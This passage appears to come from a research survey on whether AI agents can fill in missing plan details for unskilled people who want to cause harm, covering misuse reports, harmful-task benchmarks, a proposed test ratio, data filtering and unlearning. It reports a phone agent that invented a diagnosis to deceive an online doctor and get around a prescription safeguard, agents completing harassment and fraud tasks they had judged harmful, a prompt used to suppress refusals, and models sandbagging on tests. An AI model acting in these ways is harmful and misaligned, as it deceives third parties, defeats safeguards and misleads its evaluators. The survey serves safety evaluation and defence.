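Earlier cases come closer to showing that an operator lacked the skill. An August 2025 threat report (Anthropic, 2025) describes someone selling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's judgement that the seller "appears to have been dependent on AI". It also quotes Anthropic on employment scams in which people who could not otherwise write basic code, or communicate professionally in English, passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. If that is right, the model was regularly doing work these people could not do themselves. However, investigators made these judgements by reading conversations, and nobody tested the people without the model.

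The same report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in a month and extort them. ASIS International's *Cyber Crime at Scale* points out that Claude Code gave the criminal speed and scale more than knowledge. Anthropic wrote that such attacks would be harder and slower by hand, which is weaker than saying the criminal could not have carried them out.

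The way evidence reaches investigators skews all these collections. Attackers who leave their logs where others can find them are more careless than those who do not, so recovered logs probably overrepresent beginners. A company's report on its own platform omits anyone the company failed to detect and anyone running a model on their own computer. Neither kind of source therefore shows what share of novices succeed.

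Across its cases, Anthropic found that humans still chose the targets, reviewed what the agent brought back and decided how to profit from it. Much of this depends on private details that the operators could easily supply, such as which company to rob.

### Phone agents and the details people filled in

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen, tapping and typing. The team collected 144 harmful tasks from cases that Chinese authorities and media had disclosed. Harassment was the largest group, and others included fraud, fake reviews and buying restricted goods. The team ran five agents on 50 tasks each, using real phones and real apps, whereas AgentHarm, an earlier test of harmful agent tasks, used simulated tools. A person had to approve each action, and blocked the final harmful one, such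 as tapping "send", but counted the task as complete if the agent had got that far.

The agents completed 68.8% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.4 completed 6% and refused 76%, while the other four completed between 78% and 96%, with an average of 84.5%.

The 68.8% measures how often agents succeeded at harmful instructions that already contained the target and most of the plan, not how often they succeeded when given only a bare goal. The disclosed cases usually lacked the details an agent would need. A case might say that someone had published a person's private information, without saying what the information was, which app they used or whether they put it in a post or a comment. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote the harmful content by hand, then used a language model to match each task to particular apps and functions, and reviewed the results.

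The tasks also required little expertise. When the researchers did the same 50 tasks themselves, they took an average of 78 seconds per task. A novice who can use a phone could do most of them unaided, so an agent's advantage is that it can repeat them cheaply. The fastest agent in the real-phone tests took 58 seconds per task and ran on a single consumer graphics card.

A separate set of trial runs came closer to gap-filling. Sun and colleagues, playing a malicious user, told several agents to buy combinations of products that could produce toxic substances or explosions. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not among the models in the main tests, found that one product needed a prescription. Without being told how to handle this, it chose a medical diagnosis, presented it to an online doctor as the user's own, obtained the prescription and paid for the order. The researchers had enabled payment without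 a password on the account it used.

The user's request included neither the obstacle nor a way around it. An agent that treated the diagnosis as a private detail would have asked the user for a real prescription and stopped if there wasn't one. This agent invented a diagnosis plausible enough for a doctor to accept, which takes a little medical knowledge. Agents sometimes exceed the wishes of well-meaning operators too, but here the invention removed a safeguard meant to stop such purchases. Sun and colleagues describe a single run and do not say how often this would happen. They also decided what the agent should buy, so the run does not show that it could have worked out the chemistry.

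In another trial, the researchers asked the agent to post advertisements for concert tickets, of a kind used in scams, in the comments of a social network. The agent looked for posts about concerts and adapted its comment to each one. It therefore chose whom to approach, a decision that the criminals in Anthropic's cases mostly made themselves.

### Recognising harm and carrying on

An agent might have executed these tasks because it didn't realise that they were harmful. To check, Sun and colleagues showed models the same 144 tasks and asked whether each was harmful and why. The table compares the answers with how often the models refused when they received the tasks as instructions. In the refusal test, each agent worked through recorded screens instead of a live phone.

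| Model | Judged harmful when asked | Refused when told to do it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 2.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 8.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 0% |

Asking whether a task is harmful suggests that it might be, so a model could score well by calling every task harmful. To guard against this, the researchers included 144 harmless tasks. The three smallest models in the table, which never refused, also never called a harmless task harmful. Seed-2.0-Pro called about 15% of them harmful. The researchers also graded the reasons two of the models gave for their correct answers, and the average grades were 4.2 and 3.8 out of 5.

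The refusal rates may be slightly too low, because the recorded test ended as soon as an agent took a step that differed from the recording, even if the agent might have refused later. On real phones, where agents could continue, GPT-5.4 refused twice as often, but the two open models tested there still refused nothing.

Sun and colleagues looked for a cause inside two of the smaller models. They identified the internal units that respond more strongly to harmful questions than to harmless ones, and found that these units were much less active when a harmful request was given as a task than when it was asked as a question. They suggest that training on phone tasks may have weakened earlier safety training, or that safety training on questions and answers may not transfer well to tasks, but they did not test which is right.

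Prompting the larger models to think about harm made them refuse much more often. When Seed-2.0-Pro had to reflect on whether its own output was harmful, its refusals rose from 8.3% to 95.1%. But it also took about 2.7 times as long, and its success rate on a separate set of harmless tasks fell from 71.6% to 67.3%. AutoGLM-Phone's refusals rose only from zero to 4.9%.

These results make it less reassuring that a novice may have to reveal a harmful aim to get a good plan. Recognizing the aim helps only if the agent acts on that recognition, and most of these agents did not.

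Refusal did get in the way once, when the researchers were preparing the study's tasks. They first asked the language model DeepSeek V3.2 to fill in the harmful content for 100 tasks, but it refused so often that 71 of the outputs were unusable, and they then wrote the content by hand. A request to write an insult or someone's private details is close to what safety training on text has long covered. Choosing an app and a way of posting the result looks like ordinary phone use, and the researchers were able to use a language model for that part, generating 2,400 candidate tasks. Whether a model refused to fill a gap seems to have depended more on how harmful the missing detail looked by itself than on the purpose of the task.

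## Do dangerous-capability tests measure gap-filling, and should they?

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a company's network. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Several of these tests have versions that give the agent more or less information, but it is hard to tell from the results how well a novice would do without an expert's plan.

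### What the tests vary now

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing harmful goals at several levels of specification. It contains 110 harmful tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task has a detailed version and an open-ended version that omits some details. Each version comes with and without a hint about which tool to use first, which makes 440 variants in all.

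The main results average all four versions. GPT-4o, for example, scored 48.4% overall, refused 48.9% of the tasks, and scored 90.1% on those it didn't refuse. These figures don't show whether it did worse when details were missing. The sample tasks in the paper are labeled for detail and hints, so testers could calculate separate scores from the logs of past runs.

Even separate scores wouldn't measure gap-filling cleanly. Each task comes with only two to eight tools, which can reveal much of the plan. An agent told to organise an offsite could guess most of the steps if its only tools were a hotel search, a shared calendar and an email account. The standard instructions also tell the agent not to ask follow-up questions, so it has to guess private details that a real operator would readily provide. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can sometimes miss a correct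 run in which the agent asks for more information. An agent could therefore score low on the open-ended tasks because it lacked private details as easily as because it failed to supply expert knowledge.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with and without guidance on 40 puzzles from professional security competitions. Each puzzle requires the player to find a hidden string of text. In the unguided format, the agent receives the goal and the starting files. In the guided format, it works through a series of questions, such as which file contains the weakness, and the last answer is the hidden string. From the questions, the agent learns which facts to establish and in what order, as it would from an expert's plan, but not how to establish them.

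Of the eight models tested, all from 2024, four scored higher with guidance, three scored lower and one scored the same. The largest change was three puzzles out of 40, so most of these differences may be due to chance. The step limits also differed, since the agent could take 15 steps on a whole puzzle without guidance but five on each question with it.

Other cyber tests vary what the agent knows about its target. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 1,507 known flaws in real software, and the agents must write an input that triggers each one. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses practice websites and simulated company networks.

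| Test | Least information | Most information | What the extra information covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | A harmful task with some details omitted | The detailed task and a hint | Some of the details, and the first tool to use |
| Cybench | The goal and starting files | A series of questions leading to the goal | Which facts to establish, and in what order |
| CyberGym | The program's source code | A description of the flaw, a record of the crash and the official fix | Where the flaw is and what causes it |
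| AgentCyberRange (websites) | The site's address | The vulnerable pages and the type of flaw in each | Where to look and what to look for |

When hints gave it the most information, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the AgentCyberRange websites and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the networks. These figures don't measure the difference between a novice's request and an expert's. The hints spare the agent a search it would have to do for either operator, because even an expert doesn't know which pages of an unfamiliar website are vulnerable. Unlike an expert, a novice also lacks general knowledge of how to search and what to do with the results.

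Evaluators often run only one version of a test. Wang and colleagues treat the second-lowest of CyberGym's four levels as standard. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses the same level because it resembles the work of a developer with a bug report, and because the higher levels give away part of the solution. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares the costs of security agents, runs only the "hard" variant of Cybench. These choices are reasonable for ranking models, but they leave no second score for comparison.

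### Whose skill do the thresholds refer to?

Developers' safety policies do distinguish between operators. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (uplift) in creating biological threats. Anthropic has made a similar commitment about individuals and weapons of mass destruction.

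The people described in these policies already have some technical knowledge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's policy that year referred to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. They resemble the mid-skilled operators who, according to Chan and colleagues, may gain most from AI.

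OpenAI's 2025 framework also came close to stating how much an operator has to specify. Its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities included a model that could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. This threshold didn't describe the operator, whereas the biological threshold described the operator but not how much they had to specify. Both companies revise these policies, so the current wording may differ.

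AISI grades its cyber tests from novice to expert by how much skill a person would need for the task. The grades don't measure how much of that skill the prompt supplies. An agent might pass an expert-level test because a specialist wrote the prompt, or with one sentence from somebody who knows nothing about security.

AISI also helped to study how test conditions affect results when it led the cyber part of an exercise with testing bodies from several countries (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The testers varied the computing budget, the number of attempts, the randomness of the model's output, the available tools and the style of the prompt, but not how much of the plan the prompt contained.

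Another part of the exercise included harmless tasks with missing information, such as messaging a person who shares a name with other contacts. An agent could pass these tasks by asking for clarification. AgentHarm's standard instructions rule out asking, so a model that looked cautious on these tasks could have no opportunity to show the same caution in AgentHarm.

### Why an expert's score may not be enough

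Testers try to elicit a model's best performance, so they write careful prompts, choose suitable tools and fix problems in the set-up. The resulting score measures what the model can do when experts set it up, but not whether less skilled people could get the same results. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, for instance, the prompt was only a paragraph, but specialists had built the rest of the set-up.

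Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people without AI, the AI without people, and the two together. Their main measure is an uplift ratio, U, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. If 2% of novices complete a task without AI and 20% complete it with AI, U is 10.

This ratio works poorly for the tasks that cause most concern. If no novice can do a task unaided, U is infinite whether the model raises their success rate to 5% or to 50%. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that people have gained an entirely new ability. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a developer compare two models that both have an infinite U.

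If a novice delegates the whole task, a test of the model alone may predict the result well, but only if the test starts from a request that a novice might write, rather than an expert's prompt.

A second argument comes from risk analysis. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that risk depends on how often people misuse a capability and how much damage follows, as well as on the capability itself. The factors they say tests leave out include two that gap-filling directly affects: how accessible a tool is to people with little expertise, and whether it enlarges the pool of attackers.

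Language models can write convincing scam emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails was probably not what held scammers back. A test that starts from a bare goal is less likely to overstate the importance of a single skill, because the agent has to deal with every digital step, including whichever one is the real obstacle.

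Some researchers already treat planning from an open-ended goal as a distinct capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposal for grading agents' autonomy, places a system for an energy company at its third level. The system can choose and run its own database queries, but it follows an established workflow. To reach the fourth level, it would have to break an open-ended goal into a plan by itself.

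### Why a separate test may be unnecessary

A good best-effort test already gives an upper bound on what a novice could achieve with the model. Suppose specialists give a model their best plan, tools and advice, and it still succeeds in only 2% of attempts. A novice who gives it a one-sentence request is unlikely to do better, so another test would add work without changing the conclusion.

The upper limit holds only if the testers found the model's best performance. An expert's plan can hold an agent back if it prescribes a method the agent is bad at, or if the agent could use a better one. This may explain some of the lower scores with guidance in Cybench, though chance and the different step limits could also account for them. Testers should therefore take the highest score at any specification level as the upper limit, so they need to run the one-sentence version at least once.

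Another objection is that if a high score shows a model can carry out a serious attack with an expert's help, it hardly matters whether the model would have done equally well from a one-sentence request. The developer would already need safeguards, since experts, insiders and organised groups can misuse the model too. Most safeguards also apply to everyone, because a developer usually can't tell how skilled an anonymous user is.

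Gap-filling may also just be general ability. Vaccaro and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable. If every model that improves at hacking also improves at planning a hack, a tester could predict the novice's result from scores that developers already publish.

Nobody seems to have tested this for harmful tasks. Results on harmless tasks suggest that gap-related skills can differ between models of similar ability. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did equally well when given all the information, but GPT-5.4 passed about three times as many tasks when both had to ask for missing details. However, those details were private, and recognising that a private detail is missing is different from supplying an expert one. The objection is still open, and data from about a dozen models would do much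 to settle it.

Comparing a bare goal with an expert's plan also creates a security risk. Somebody has to write the plan, and a collection of expert plans for serious harm would itself be dangerous. A developer or government body would have to keep the most hazardous tasks secret, which would make the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Decisions that would depend on the result

Having both scores would matter most when a model does well with an expert's plan. The table gives plausible responses rather than rules from any developer's policy.

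| With an expert's plan | From a one-sentence goal | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No new safeguards on this evidence, and a retest for the next model |
| High | Low | Concentrate on skilled misuse, for example by checking who gets access to specialist versions |
| High | High | Plan for misuse by many more people, and treat short requests as seriously as detailed ones |

A policy with a threshold for novices needs a novice's score as well as an expert's. A model might cross a threshold for helping experts and remain well below one for helping novices, and the expert's score alone couldn't show that.

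The result could also determine when to run a human trial. Vaccaro and colleagues note that such trials can take months, while new models come out much faster. They suggest using statistics from earlier trials to predict uplift from cheaper benchmark scores, then running a new trial only when the prediction is worrying. The score from a one-sentence goal could be one of those scores. A jump in it between two models with similar expert scores would be a good reason to run a trial with real novices.

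A developer might also retest when only the software around the model has changed. An agent product that adds planning templates, checks its own work and retries failed steps could greatly improve a novice's results. A test based on expert prompts might miss this improvement, since the experts were already providing that help.

The result of a gap-filling test would matter less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't restrict it to trusted users or monitor requests once it's released. The result could still help governments estimate how many people might now be able to do harm, and so how much to spend on defences.

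A separate test of gap-filling looks worthwhile for models that get middling or high scores with an expert's help, at least until someone shows that general ability predicts the result. It isn't worth running in full on models that fail almost everything even with that help.

### A test built from existing methods

In one possible design, evaluators would write each task at several levels of specification. At the lowest level, the agent would receive only a one-sentence goal. The second level would add the main stages, the third would add the method for each stage, and the highest would give the full plan, with checks and what to do if a step fails. Nearly all parts of this design come from existing tests, but no developer is known to use it.

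For a harmless task such as exporting cheese, the least detailed version might be "Get my cheese into shops in Canada by March". The full plan would specify the packaging, transport temperature, customs code, order of the paperwork, exporter's budget and shops' addresses. All versions must have the same goal. In CyberGym, an agent given only the source code could find a real flaw other than the one being tested for, so its lower score would partly reflect a vaguer target.

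Evaluators would also remove expert details and private details separately, using Pu and colleagues' removal method. This produces four versions of the instruction:

| | Private details included | Private details removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert details included** | The full plan | A professional's plan without the budget or addresses |
| **Expert details removed** | A novice's careful brief | The one-sentence goal |

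A simulated operator would then answer the agent's questions, as in the tests by Pu and colleagues, where the operator told the agent to use its best judgement about anything other than the removed details. To simulate a novice, testers could change the operator slightly so that it knows the budget and the addresses but answers a question about customs codes with "I don't know, you decide". They could repeat the runs with a simulated expert who can answer both kinds of question, to measure how much an operator's expertise helps once the work has begun.

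A simulated novice may give the model better information than a real one would, since real people often leave out facts the model needs, as they did in Bean and colleagues' medical study. Evaluators should compare the simulated novice with real ones on harmless tasks, and adjust it if real people give vaguer or less accurate answers.

Each harmful task also needs a harmless version with similar steps, so that testers can see whether an agent can fill such gaps when it has no reason to refuse. Andriushchenko and colleagues made one for every AgentHarm task. In one pair, the agent contacts a document forger in the harmful version and a consulate about a lost passport in the harmless one. The two versions are not always equally difficult, though. GPT-4o scored about 90% on both the harmless tasks and the harmful ones it didn't refuse, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on the harmless tasks and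 91% on the harmful ones it didn't refuse.

Testers should score the outcome, not the method, because an agent with a one-sentence goal may find a method that the expert never considered and shouldn't lose marks for it. CyberGym scores outcomes automatically, counting an input as a success if it crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one.

Every version should have the same limits on time, steps and computing, unlike the two formats in Cybench. Each version also needs several attempts and more than one wording. In the international exercise, about half the tasks in one set had both successful and failed attempts, and the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts before levelling off. Changing only the style of the prompt lowered one model's average on that set from 67.5% to about 62%. A failure caused by a single badly worded goal could therefore be mistaken for a failure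 of planning.

### The ratio R

The main result would be a ratio:

R = success rate from a one-sentence goal ÷ success rate from an expert's plan

An R near 1 means the agent does almost as well without the plan, and an R near 0 means it depends on the plan. Here are invented results for two models on 100 tasks. The simulated operator can answer questions about private details in every row.

| Instruction | Model A | Model B |
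|---|---|---|
| Expert's full plan | 60% | 62% |
| Plan without private details | 54% | 57% |
| Plan without expert details | 8% | 53% |
| One-sentence goal | 6% | 50% |
| **R** | **0.10** | **0.81** |

A tester who reported only each model's best score would report 60% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 tasks. But a novice would succeed about eight times as often with model B as with model A. As the middle rows show, this is because model A can ask for missing private details but can't replace what the expert knew. In the ten-choice model, a small fall in accuracy on each choice would produce a large difference of this kind.

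R should always be reported with the two scores behind it, because it measures dependence on a plan, not danger. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with the plan and 4.5% without it has an R of 0.9. A second model that succeeds 90% of the time with the plan and 36% without it has an R of only 0.4, but a novice who has no plan would succeed eight times as often with the second model as with the first. R also doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out what the novice could do with no AI at all, and estimating that still takes trials with people.

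### What could distort the ratio

Model A's low score might reflect refusals rather than poor planning. A model that could complete half the tasks from a one-sentence goal but refused 88% of them at random would succeed 6% of the time, as model A does. Refusals that affect every version equally don't change the ratio, because they lower both halves in the same proportion. They distort the ratio when a model refuses bare goals more often than detailed plans, or the reverse.

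Leaving refused tasks out of the score, as Liu and colleagues did with twelve attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, doesn't fully correct for refusals, because the remaining tasks may not be typical. On AgentHarm's private tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73.5% and scored 37.4% on the rest. When testers used a prompt designed to suppress refusals, it refused 15.2% and scored 80.7% on the rest. The same model therefore looked mediocre or highly capable on the same set of tasks, depending on the prompt. A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing a version of the model without refusal training. Outside testers who can't get one have to rely more on the harmless versions of the tasks.

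An agent may get a missing step from a file, a website or the names of its tools. This is legitimate, since a real novice's agent could search the web too, but it makes R depend partly on what the testers made available. Testers can add irrelevant tools, run some tests without internet access and record where the agent found each important detail. Comparing those runs would show how much the agent knew and how much it looked up.

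If a model can recall a memorised solution from a one-sentence request, R will be close to 1 even if the model couldn't plan an unfamiliar task. Zhang and colleagues chose recent puzzles for Cybench to reduce this risk, and AgentHarm withholds 30% of its tasks from public use. A much higher R on published tasks than on new ones would be a warning sign of memorisation.

Some models may recognise an evaluation and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Like refusals, sandbagging cancels out of the comparison between versions if it halves every score, but not if one version looks more like a test than the other. A single harmful sentence in an otherwise empty practice system might look artificial, while a long professional plan might pass for real work. Testers should surround both versions with realistic files and messages, and they can check the model's written reasoning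 for comments about being evaluated.

R is unstable when the scores are low. In Cybench, GPT-4o solved five puzzles without guidance and seven with it, a ratio of 0.71. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 2.1, so the data fit both an agent that depends heavily on guidance and one that does better without it. For the invented models, the intervals are about 0.05 to 0.22 for A and 0.63 to 1.03 for B, so 100 tasks are enough to tell them apart. Models with ratios of 0.5 and 0.6 would need many more. When the score with the plan is below about 20%, testers would do better to publish the two scores and leave out R.

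## Can gap-filling for harmful tasks be separated from ordinary helpfulness?

A developer whose model can plan a serious attack from a one-sentence goal would like to remove that ability without stopping the model from planning the cheesemaker's export. People who think this is possible may mean that the developer could remove the ability only for harmful tasks, that the agent could keep the ability but decline to use it for harm, or that the developer could limit the ability to certain people.

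Developers might try to separate harmful gap-filling from ordinary helpfulness by removing the ability, having the agent refuse harmful requests, or restricting who can use it, and one of these methods may work where another fails. A locksmith can't forget how to open strangers' doors without also forgetting how to open customers' doors, but can turn down a job that looks like a burglary or work only for people who prove they live at the address.

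### Removing the skill of planning

Carlini and colleagues attribute Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software, which Anthropic did not explicitly train, to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy that also made it better at repairing flaws. If they are right, there may be no separate attack-planning skill for developers to remove. Defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it, and they search in much the same way as attackers.

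The two skills don't always advance together, though. A month earlier, Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. So a model can be much more useful to defenders than to attackers, at least for a while. But Anthropic doesn't claim to have produced that difference on purpose, and Mythos Preview was good at both. Anthropic's account of where the skill at exploiting flaws came from also doesn't show whether it could be removed, since nobody trained a second version without examples of attacks to see what it could still do.

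General planning looks even harder to remove selectively. A model can learn from recipes, building schedules and software manuals how to order steps, choose methods and work back from a deadline. No filter could single out training documents that teach these skills only for harmful goals.

### Removing the knowledge a plan needs

Knowledge of a particular field may be easier to remove, because a model gets it from a small share of its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology that might help someone make a weapon from the documents used in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 biology documents, then flagged every training document that contained two or more of the terms. Their strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, which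 made up 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. In one question format that kept models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

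O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtering lasted by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on text about the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would still cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Obtaining the text may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research datasets they relied on cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

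Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that work with proteins instead of language. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data and compared the resulting models with unfiltered ones, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting the effects of mutations. Filtered models improved with size only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The filter was highly selective, although one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss. But restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing.

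Filters can also remove parts of documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one thirtieth of the compute.

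The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that difficulty for several methods. Its own method removed the documents with the most medical content and, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The paper compared this with filtering alone and with unlearning. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it, and here the paper applied it to a model trained on filtered text.

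The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right answers, so a good method raises it a lot for medicine and very little for anything else.

| Method | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Rise in loss, general subjects | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
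| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

All four methods harmed performance in biology more than in general subjects, so removing knowledge of one field also removes some knowledge of related fields. A filter for dangerous virology would probably also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

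Suppression during training lasted about 20 times as long as document filtering. But two million tokens is only around 1.5 million words, which is tiny compared with the text used in pretraining. Token filtering also looks less durable in the table than in Rathi and Radford's results. They found it about ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as unlearning, compared with about 1.5 times here. The two teams used different models and set-ups, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

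Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it without training a new model. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that made a model much worse at answering questions about offensive cybersecurity while barely affecting its performance on general computing questions. This suggests that some knowledge of attacks can be separated from other computing knowledge. Because the test used questions and answers, it doesn't show that a developer can also separate the skill of finding flaws in unfamiliar code.

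Unlearning may also hide what a model knows without removing it. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reverses the usual method by trying to make a model forget everything outside a permitted field. After the model was trained further on just 400 ordinary examples, about 40% of attempts to get harmful output from it succeeded. The paper concludes that unlearning had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

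### What happens when the agent can search

An agent fills many gaps by looking things up, so it may be able to find facts missing from its training the same way. O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, an extra safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, made the abstracts much less useful to them. But no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

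*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that had unlearned facts about public figures and were then given tools such as web search. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer the models reproduced, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |
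| After unlearning and training against recovery | – | 47.5 |

Unlearning lowered the score by 13 points when the model had no tools, but by only 6 when it had them. In a similar test on the contents of books, unlearning cut the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and access to tools raised it to 29.8.

The last row shows a partial fix. Chen and colleagues gave the model its highest reward for refusing or giving an uninformative reply, and penalised it for searching for the forgotten fact or revealing it. The model can still find the answer but has learned not to, so this is no longer removal. Its score on questions about related facts it was supposed to keep also fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

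Agents may be able to rebuild procedures as well as facts. *OBLIVION* (2026), a benchmark for taking skills away from deployed agents, reports that an agent can use its basic tools to reconstruct a revoked skill from leftover material. The paper recommends testing whether the agent can still complete the whole workflow, because checking that the skill is gone isn't enough.

In reply to the search objection, O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it too, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a plan with many steps, because a novice may not know which facts to look for. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study did badly with only the internet.

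But a filtered agent might not know what to look for either. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the relevant passage, and questions about a public figure usually include something obvious to search for, but a one-sentence goal doesn't list the facts a plan will need. No study described here tested whether an agent without knowledge of a field could work out what to search for and then assemble a plan, so removing that knowledge could be anything from a minor delay to a serious obstacle.

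### Declining to use the skill

An agent can discover a harmful purpose through the same inference that helps it serve its operator. For example, an agent that reads old emails to work out the budget for an offsite could also find the operator's notes about a colleague they want to frighten.

Private details tend to reveal more about an operator's purpose than expert details do. A method for finding software flaws is the same whoever uses it, but who owns the software and whether they have agreed to the test are clues to the operator's purpose. An agent that has to look up or ask for a private detail therefore gets a chance to notice harm.

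Developers have mostly trained models to refuse when a request seems harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical figures about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although the information would have been equally useful to an attacker.

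Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, one score measures how helpful an answer is (h) and another how well it keeps to the safety rules (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question is fully helpful but breaks the rules badly, with h = 1 and s = 0.1. Its reward is 0.1. A refusal is perfectly safe but almost useless, with h = 0.1 and s = 1, so its reward is also 0.1. A general overview with some safe alternatives might have h = 0.6 and s = 1. Its reward would be 0.6, so training makes the model favour it. For a harmless question, the full answer gets a reward of 1.

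The test under the rules is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may describe car thieves' best-known methods in broad terms but may not give working instructions. If someone states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. One was a controlled pair, meant to differ only in safety training. The other was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in general ability. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules rated the answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

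| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answer judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

(The helpfulness rows leave out ties.)

Automated grading of answers to about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts, where the purpose was unclear. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled pair were equally safe, but the model trained on safe completions was more helpful by about half a point on a four-point scale. On these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

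OpenAI was studying its own method, and the controlled comparison showed a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests about illicit acts. Still, the human reviewers and automated graders mostly agreed, and because the comparison was controlled, the training probably caused the gain in helpfulness. Other researchers are also looking for alternatives to a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

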